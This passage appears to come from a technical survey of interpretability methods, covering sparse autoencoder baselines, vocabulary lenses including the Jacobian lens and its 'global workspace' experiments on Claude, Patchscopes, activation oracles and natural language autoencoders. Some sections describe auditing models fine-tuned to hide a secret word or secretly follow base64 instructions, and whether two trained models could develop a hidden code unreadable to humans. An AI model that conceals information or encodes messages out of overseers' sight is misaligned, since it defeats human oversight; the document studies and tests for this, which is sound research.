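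For steering, a language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any criterion gives 0. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning, and difference of means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task. Korznikov and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalize poorly across tasks. That study tested SAE features as inputs for probes.

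The strongest reply from 2026 is that the SAEs in *AxBench* may have had good features with bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features whose activity predicted a tag, then chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used the same strength for all features. With these changes, SAEs scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still did worse than prompting.

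This result shows what well-chosen features can do, but not how often an SAE has a suitable feature for a given concept, because Jørgensen and Hansen first filtered the features for signs that they would steer well and then kept only the 50 best matches. Their method also needs labelled data, which removes one of the original advantages of SAEs. *AxBench*, however, doesn't test discovery, the task that best suits an unsupervised method.

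### Random features that score well

The strongest 2026 evidence against SAEs concerns the scores researchers use to judge them. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B but kept either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights fixed at random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Random decoder directions | Random encoder weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
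| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row is for JumpReLU SAEs and the other two are for BatchTopK. Guessing would score 0.50 in the detection test. The SAE with random directions probably does so well because it has 73,728 features, and some of them will track almost any concept by chance. Finding a feature that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has learned it.

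In a third version, the directions could move during training as long as their cosine with their random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. This version explained 79% of the variance, matched the trained SAE at editing, and scored 0.88 for how well labels predicted activity, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. The restriction still left the features a good deal of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to it, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The fully random versions are therefore the better control.

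Those versions are clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, which suggests that ordinary training finds something useful. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. A new SAE should at least beat these baselines by a wide margin before anyone treats its features as the model's own.

### From features to causes

Knowing which features are active isn't enough to tell which ones affect the output. Templeton and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the difference between two logits changes along the feature's direction. For a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", they compared the logits for "sad" and "happy". The two features with the largest estimated effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. The most active features,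 by contrast, included one that responded to "be" in phrases like "want to be". The estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the effects of removing each feature, but they cover only one layer and don't show how one feature leads to another.

Transcoders help fill in those steps. Shi and colleagues describe them as an extension of sparse reconstruction to a layer's computation. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a few active features, so it can replace the MLP. With the attention weights and rescaling factors held fixed for a given prompt, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later one, straight along the residual stream, is the earlier feature's strength times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder weights. An attribution graph shows the active features as nodes and these effects as arrows, from the prompt's tokens to the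 output logits. The graph describes the substitute network, whose features can split or absorb one another as an SAE's can, and it needs extra nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct. Researchers therefore have to check its arrows by intervening on the original model.

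## Reading an activation through the model's own vocabulary

A vocabulary lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary a direction, labeled with that token. This saves researchers from working out what each direction means, which they must do after training a sparse autoencoder. For any layer and position, the lens ranks the tokens by how strongly the activation points along their directions, which produces a short list of words.

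The unembedding does something similar with the final vector. To read an earlier activation $h_\ell$, a lens replaces all the later layers with one linear map:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling step before it, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The three main lenses differ only in the map $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$.

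| Lens | Map $M_\ell$ | Offset $b_\ell$ | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | identity | none | nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens | one matrix per layer | one vector per layer | training to match the model's own predictions |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | average derivative $J_\ell$ | none | measuring how changes in $h_\ell$ affect the final vectors |

The logit lens works well in late layers, which make only small changes to the residual stream before the unembedding. Earlier layers may store the same concept along different directions, in which case the logit lens often returns meaningless fragments. The tuned lens corrects for this, but its training favours maps that predict the model's next token, regardless of what else the activation contains.

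Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens and tested it on Anthropic's Claude models. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it describes how a small change in the activation at position $t$ changes the final vector at position $t'$. The lens uses the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right],$$

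taken over positions $t$, the same and all later positions $t'$, and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to the training data. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector of one token, and its dot product with an activation gives that token's score, apart from rescaling.

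### Why the Jacobian lens averages over contexts

The derivative in a single context reflects both what a direction means and how the model is using it there. Suppose a direction stands for "spider". The invented numbers below show how much a small push along it raises three logits in four contexts.

| Context | "spider" | "8" | "silk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the animal's legs | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
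| A question about what it spins | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| A request to name the animal | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A story that mentions it again later | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A lens computed from the question about legs would label this direction "8", but the lens averaged over contexts labels it "spider", because that is the only word the direction promotes in every context.

Because the J-lens averages over later positions, an activation can score highly for a word that the model will produce only much later, or only if someone asks. The J-lens can also register components in the dark space, which the logit lens barely detects. But it misses the effect of a direction that raises a word's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, because the average is zero.

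### Three readings of the same activations

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of the model's depth. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a question about Mars whose answer was "red". The top J-lens token was "color" in fairly early layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens already gave "red" at layer 38 and in later layers.

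They then assembled six sets of prompts, each of which required the model to compute a known word that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The J-lens was the best at finding this word in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two. The tuned lens found almost nothing in the two sets where the next token was only a full stop or a line break. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token in most layers.

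In early layers, the tuned lens predicts the next token better than the logit lens, but its fitted matrix there is almost the identity, so the advantage comes from the offset it adds, which is the same for every activation. A lens can therefore improve its predictions without extracting more information from the activation, which makes agreement with the model's output a poor test of a decoder.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

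To continue "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the activation:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\tilde c - c).$$

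The columns of $V$ are the two J-lens vectors, and multiplying $h$ by the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the strengths $c$ at which they best fit $h$. The vector $\tilde c$ is $c$ with its two entries swapped.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is (2, 0, 5). The pseudoinverse gives strengths of 2 for "spider" and 0 for "ant". The dot product of the activation with "ant" is 1.2 because the two vectors overlap, and the pseudoinverse corrects for this overlap. Swapping the two strengths changes the activation to (1.2, 1.6, 5). The last entry stays the same because its direction is perpendicular to both vectors.

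Making this swap at every token of the prompt changed the model's answer from "8" to "6". The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-hop questions, which need one unstated step before the answer. The answer matching the swapped-in concept became the most likely one in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping an intermediate concept such as "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answer directly ("8" for "6"), by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" swap worked only because its vector also contained a little of "8", it should take effect in the same layers as the direct swap.

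In another test, the researchers gave the model a line ending in "night" to complete as a couplet. At the start of the next line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

They also tested whether the same swap works for many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none of the trials for numbers. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions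 that don't match the J-lens vectors of the number words.

### The J-space and its tests

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they typically span the whole residual stream. With enough of them, one could rebuild any activation, even one with no verbal content. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything that can be built from a few J-lens vectors $v_i$ with no negative strengths:

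$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0\Big\}.$$

They usually set $k$ to at most 25. With three J-lens vectors in a plane and $k = 1$, the J-space would be three rays from the origin, although the vectors span the plane. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to the activation, which the researchers approximate with a search procedure. Subtracting this component from the activation leaves the remainder.

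To test whether the J-space matters for what a model reports, they built concept vectors without using the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. With $k = 16$, the J-space component accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and used the J-space component and the remainder separately to swap the chosen sport for another.

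For the two-hop questions, they averaged activations from other prompts that implied the same unstated concept. The J-space component, with $k = 25$, typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance in this case.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers (naming task) | New answer is the likeliest (two-hop questions) |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
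| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers held the concept's J-lens strengths at their values from an unmodified run, which blocked later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects reasoning mostly by causing later layers to write the concept there.

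The naming result is less surprising than the reasoning result, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output words. That does not guarantee that a model will use those directions for a step it never writes down. In the naming task, the researchers also rescaled both parts to the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so this test compares the parts' effects at equal size, not at their natural sizes.

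A concept can be present in the J-space without making the model say the word immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read this message. The model named lightning only when it reported the thought, not earlier in its reply. They also identified the 1% of attention heads in these layers that best copy J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching off those heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads caused no such drop.

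### Twenty-five directions, but fewer ideas

To measure how much the J-space holds at once, the researchers rebuilt activations from more and more J-lens vectors until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. In the middle layers, this took a median of about 25 vectors. These vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions did.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the capacity at a few dozen concepts. An experiment in the research paper suggests this is too high if "concept" means a separate idea. The researchers had the model read long lists of unrelated words and counted how many of those words were among the top 25 J-lens tokens. At any point, only about six were in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, and only one or two were in the top 25 in a single layer.

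Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the model had read a few animal names, nearly all 80 on the list ranked highly, including those it had not yet read. Many active vectors can therefore represent a single idea, in this case "animals". When the list changed to colours, the animal names dropped out of the top ranks within a few words.

### What survives without the J-space

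To see which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from outputting the token it was about to produce.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, finding the odd one out and extracting answers from a passage. When the intervention covered the widest band of layers, its accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets, trivia questions and decoding a simple cipher. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps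 partly substituted for the J-space.

The researchers interpret the pattern as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. However, most of the tasks the model could still do involve choosing among given options or copying from a passage, while the tasks it failed require it to produce its own words. Removing word directions could hurt word production more generally, because the researchers protected only the next token and not words planned for later. But the model still wrote fluent text and mathematics solutions, which is evidence against this being the full explanation.

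A more specific test avoids much of this problem by changing one fact and asking the model for it in different ways. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
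| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

Results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" ranked highly in the J-lens in all the tasks, but only some of the answers depended on it. A word in a J-lens readout, like information found by a probe, may therefore play no part in the task.

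### A count that guides line breaks but stays out of the lens

Conversely, a model can use information that the J-lens doesn't show. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, discussed earlier, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve in its activations. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 similar fixed-width text and varied the task.

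When the model continued one such passage, it broke the line at about the right place, although no number appeared near the top of the J-lens at any position. Swapping every count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked for the line's width, the model answered "46", and number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", for "forty-six", and after the swap it answered "S". Although the model never wrote a number in this case, numbers appeared in the lens at even more positions than before.

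The same pattern held across eleven passages. In terms of the four properties, the count is present, used and reportable, but the J-lens can't decode it until a question requires it. An empty readout is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks information, or even that it couldn't state that information if asked.

### Bringing content in on request

Instructions can also bring content into the J-space, even when the model isn't asked about that content. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting, and "orange" became the top J-lens token partway through the word "crookedly". When they told it to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

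However, the model has limited control over which concepts appear in the J-space. Mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the J-space on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as only mentioning it did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out more often.

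An instruction can add a label without changing how the model represents the text itself. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a probe trained to detect Python code, with its J-space component removed, hardly responded. In this and three similar tests, the instruction moved such probes by at most about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved them by three to six. Conversely, past-tense sentences moved the tense probe strongly, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

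Most of an activation's variance thus lies outside what the J-lens identifies as ready to report, though large components may carry little useful information. When the researchers compared a sparse autoencoder's features with J-lens vectors, many features outside the J-space tracked details such as the loop variable in a program or the first digit of a page range. Some of the remaining content may also be reportable in phrases that have no J-lens vector of their own.

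### Is the J-space a global workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues based many of their tests on global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialized processes separately, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all these processes can read. The researchers claim only a functional similarity and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

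Two neuroscientists who developed a version of the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), call the discovery a landmark but have several reservations:

- Entry into the human workspace is all-or-none, which they call ignition, and the paper had not fully demonstrated this for the J-space.
- A capacity of 25 seems high beside the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, though they suspected that many of the 25 were redundant.
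- The J-space has no dedicated units. It consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else.
- The brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, but a transformer has none within a single pass. They accept that successive layers and generated tokens may partly replace them.
- Claude has no body and no lasting memory of episodes, so any sense of self would be very different from a human one.

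To test ignition, Gurnee and colleagues mixed the embeddings of two countries and placed the mixture after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They then measured how close the resulting activation was to each country's own activation. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as the proportions changed.

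Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of all-or-none behaviour. But the part of the activation outside the J-space also became all-or-none, somewhat later and less sharply. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of a change in how the model processes its input at that depth than of a special rule for entry into the J-space. The list experiment also supports their suspicion about the 25 vectors.

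In a further test, suggested by research on conditioning in animals, they gave the model sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Preliminary results indicate that ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word when there were words in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. If this holds up, it would suggest that the J-space helps connect distant parts of a text, although attention could in principle do this without it.

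The results so far come mainly from Claude models, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers need open models to check the method. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and, with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, a demonstration on open-weight models. In the collection *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

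### Where a list of tokens falls short

In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. These layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may store such content in a form that an average derivative can't capture. The mixed-country experiment suggests that the model itself changes at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful, since one of the experiment's main measurements didn't use the lens. Even in the middle layers, some readouts make no sense to the researchers.

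The lens also doesn't show which concepts go together. For "Alice has the key and Bob has the map", it could list "Alice", "Bob", "key" and "map" without showing who has what. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" appears at best as "phot", and the reader has to guess the rest.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the method to longer words with what they call a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages for which each word was the natural continuation. The vector for a word $w$ is

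$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of that word's passages, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This is a difference of means, corrected for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. If activations followed a normal distribution and alone determined the next word, it would equal the average derivative of the word's probability, which is close to what the J-lens measures.

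The researchers used this lens to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven while the model answered a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the answer from Russian to German. The J-lens became much less reliable as words grew longer, while the template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early. In the last layer, it ranked the word the model produced next among its top ten only 67% of the time.

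The template lens still needs a vocabulary chosen in advance, which is impractical for whole phrases. The researchers therefore trained another model, based on Haiku 4.5, to propose phrases whose template vectors together reconstruct an activation. When it was given the activation just before the return statement of a faulty program, its phrases included "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. This "oracle lens" requires training two additional models, whereas the J-lens needs only one matrix per layer, computed directly from the model under study.

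## Translating an activation into sentences

A sentence can show how concepts relate, which a vocabulary lens's list of tokens cannot. Since 2024, researchers have tried to get language models to describe activations, because these models write sentences well. The first attempts used models with no training for this task. Researchers later trained a single model to answer questions about activations, or a pair of models to turn an activation into text and back.

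### Pasting an activation into a prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used patching as a way of asking a model what an activation contains:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run a model on this prompt and replace the activation at the placeholder with the saved one.
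4. Let the model continue the text.

The logit lens is a special case in which the saved activation goes straight to the last layer, so only the unembedding acts on it. Inserting the activation at an earlier layer lets most of the network help interpret it.

In one example, the source text was "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the second prompt was a list of names with short descriptions, ending in the placeholder. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the name from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model.

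| Layer | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, Princess of Wales |

This fits the earlier evidence that models assemble a name at its last token, in layers where vocabulary lenses reveal little.

The layers after the patch may supply the answer themselves, as any powerful decoder might. If a researcher patches an activation for "France" into "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris", the activation may have contained only "France". The source text can influence the answer only through the activation, because the second prompt leaves it out.

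In GPT-J, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on 6 of 12 tasks, such as naming a country's currency (51% against 18%), and significantly less accurate on one. But the scoring favoured Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared within 20 generated tokens for any choice of target layer, while the probe made only one prediction. For half of the tasks, the probe also had fewer than 40 examples in total.

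Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed much the same method at about the same time. They put the activation into five placeholder positions and started the model's reply with an offer to summarize the message. They also dealt with a side effect of using a fluent writer as a decoder. If the model writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have contained only "Mount Everest", with the rest following from ordinary habits of language. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each token $t_i$ of the description by how much the activation raised its probability:

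$$\text{score}(t_i) = p(t_i \mid t_{<i},\, h) - p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.7 with the activation and 0.1 without it, while "attraction", after "tourist", has a probability of 0.9 in both cases. The scores are 0.6 and 0, so only "Everest" depends on the activation.

The method was tested on descriptions of a simulated world, where it had to identify which of two states an object was in. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would be right about half the time.

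### Training on questions with known answers

A model that has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word may not make sense of it, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the model to interpret activations. Correct answers to train on are hard to find because nobody knows everything an activation contains. Pan and colleagues got around this by putting known information in the text. For example, an instruction tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the training question asks about the assistant's tone. Another language model writes the instructions, questions and answers, as Barez and colleagues explain.

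Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to a wider range of tasks and introduced the name for models trained in this way. An activation oracle receives a prompt that gives the layer number, one placeholder per activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

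$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}.$$

If $h_i$ is (3, 4), with length 5, and $v_i$ is (0, 20), the program shortens $v_i$ to (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle handle activations of very different sizes, but it discards their length. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it, but when Karvonen and colleagues tried this, activations grew too large during training.

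The oracle learned from a mixture of three tasks:

| Task | Example question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, from *LatentQA* | What is the assistant's tone? | the instruction |
| Classification, from seven datasets | Is this sentiment positive? | existing labels |
| Context prediction | Which tokens came just before this? | the text |

The third task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. The full training set had about one million examples, with activations from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the model's depth. Training took 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

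### Secrets that appear nowhere in the text

An oracle could answer many questions by recovering the text behind an activation and then reasoning about that text. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used tests whose answers were only in the weights of fine-tuned models. The oracle had been trained on activations from the original model, but not from the fine-tuned ones.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A second test used a model that secretly followed instructions written in an encoding called base64. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. In a third test, it also beat earlier interpretability methods at identifying which gender a model assumed its user was.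 The strongest method that didn't use activations had the tested model complete a user message that began with a phrase like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tests.

For a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave a model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. In the open models, the oracle was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model without oracle training. It reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5, where different training mixtures made no clear difference. These scores are low, but the information may have been hard to find. The fine-tuned models answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

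Oracles can also answer questions about the difference between two activations. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted the original model's activation from a fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt, then asked the oracle what the text was about. An agent that received the answers could often identify the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It did about as well as it did with an existing method that needed separate tuning for each task.

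The broader mixture helped in most of these tests. With 400,000 examples in each case, replacing some of the questions with context prediction improved most scores, and training on the full million examples did better still. But an oracle trained only on hidden instructions came close to the best earlier interpretability methods on all three secret-keeping tests, so much of the ability must come from simpler training.

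An auditor who asked for the secret word would still get a wrong one about four times out of five. The reply would give no sign of the error, because the researchers hadn't trained the oracles to express uncertainty. About 60% of the training examples reward the oracle for reproducing nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes of the released Qwen3 oracles to this habit. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an improved version that learns from text the model itself wrote and receives activations from more layers. This version is easier to use but only slightly more capable.

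### The natural language autoencoder

Oracles need questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement with a test that works for any activation: if a description is good, it should be possible to rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (AV) turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$, and the reconstructor (AR) turns the text back into an activation. Training aims to minimize

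$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

the average squared error over many activations and over the texts the verbalizer might write for each. All activations come from one layer, typically about two thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers first scale each to length 1.

The verbalizer is prompted to describe a vector in four or five snippets. The activation, multiplied by a large constant, replaces the embedding of one special token in the prompt. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. Its input is the explanation inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

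Without training, the verbalizer produces nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation as if it were a word, so the researchers began training with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. For a text on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", the list included the need to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty". The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

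Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start alone typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4.

The main stage of training then repeats these steps:

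1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write several explanations of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor rebuild the activation from each explanation, and compute the squared errors.
4. Update the reconstructor by regression, with one gradient step that reduces these errors.
5. Update the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with smaller errors more likely.

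The two models need different updates because the verbalizer picks discrete tokens, and a gradient can't pass back through that choice. For open models, the researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each explanation with others for the same activation. Suppose four explanations lead to errors of 0.30, 0.24, 0.20 and 0.26, and the reward is the negative of the error. The average error is 0.25, so the second and third explanations did better than average by 0.01 and 0.05. The update makes the tokens in those two explanations more likely, especially in the third, and the tokens in the other two less likely. The researchers actually based the reward on the logarithm of the error, though they later suspected that the explanations would be better written without it.

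They also subtracted a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the word choices of a reference model that writes normal text.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ended with FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

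### Could the two models invent a private code?

The squared error doesn't require the explanation to mean what it appears to mean, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could learn any code that both can use. Explanations run to about 500 tokens, which can carry up to 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That is about two bits for each entry of a 4,096-dimensional activation. If the entries were independent and normally distributed, rounding each to the nearest of four well-chosen values would give an FVE of 0.88, so unreadable text could achieve a higher FVE than the readable explanations.

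In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations became garbled even as the FVE rose. With the warm start and the penalty, they stayed readable, though their writing quality still declined steadily during training.

Readable text might also contain a hidden code, for example in the order of the snippets or the choice between synonyms. To look for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, as the researchers expected, because both changes remove content.

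These results are good evidence against a code based on wording or order, which would not survive translation, but weaker evidence against a code based on the claims themselves. If the verbalizer learned to mention a white jacket whenever a text was a playful poem, that detail would survive translation and help the reconstructor, but it would mislead a human reader. NLA explanations do contain many false details, though this doesn't show that the details work as a code.

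The verbalizer could also copy out the source text instead of describing the activation, and the reconstructor could easily recompute the activation from that text. Some explanations do quote the text word for word, but they can't copy all of it because the training contexts are longer than 500 tokens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can also use it to intervene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually followed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA explanation mentioned a rabbit several times.

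To test whether the model was planning this rhyme, the researchers edited the explanation. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gives a steering vector:

$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

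Suppose the activation at the line break is (6, 8), with length 10. The reconstructor gives (0.6, 0.8) for the original explanation and (0.9, 0.4) for the edited one, so $\Delta$ is (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the program adds (3, −4) and the activation becomes (9, 4). The original reconstruction points in exactly the same direction as the original activation, so the result is ten times the edited reconstruction. When reconstructions are imperfect, using the difference helps because errors common to both cancel.

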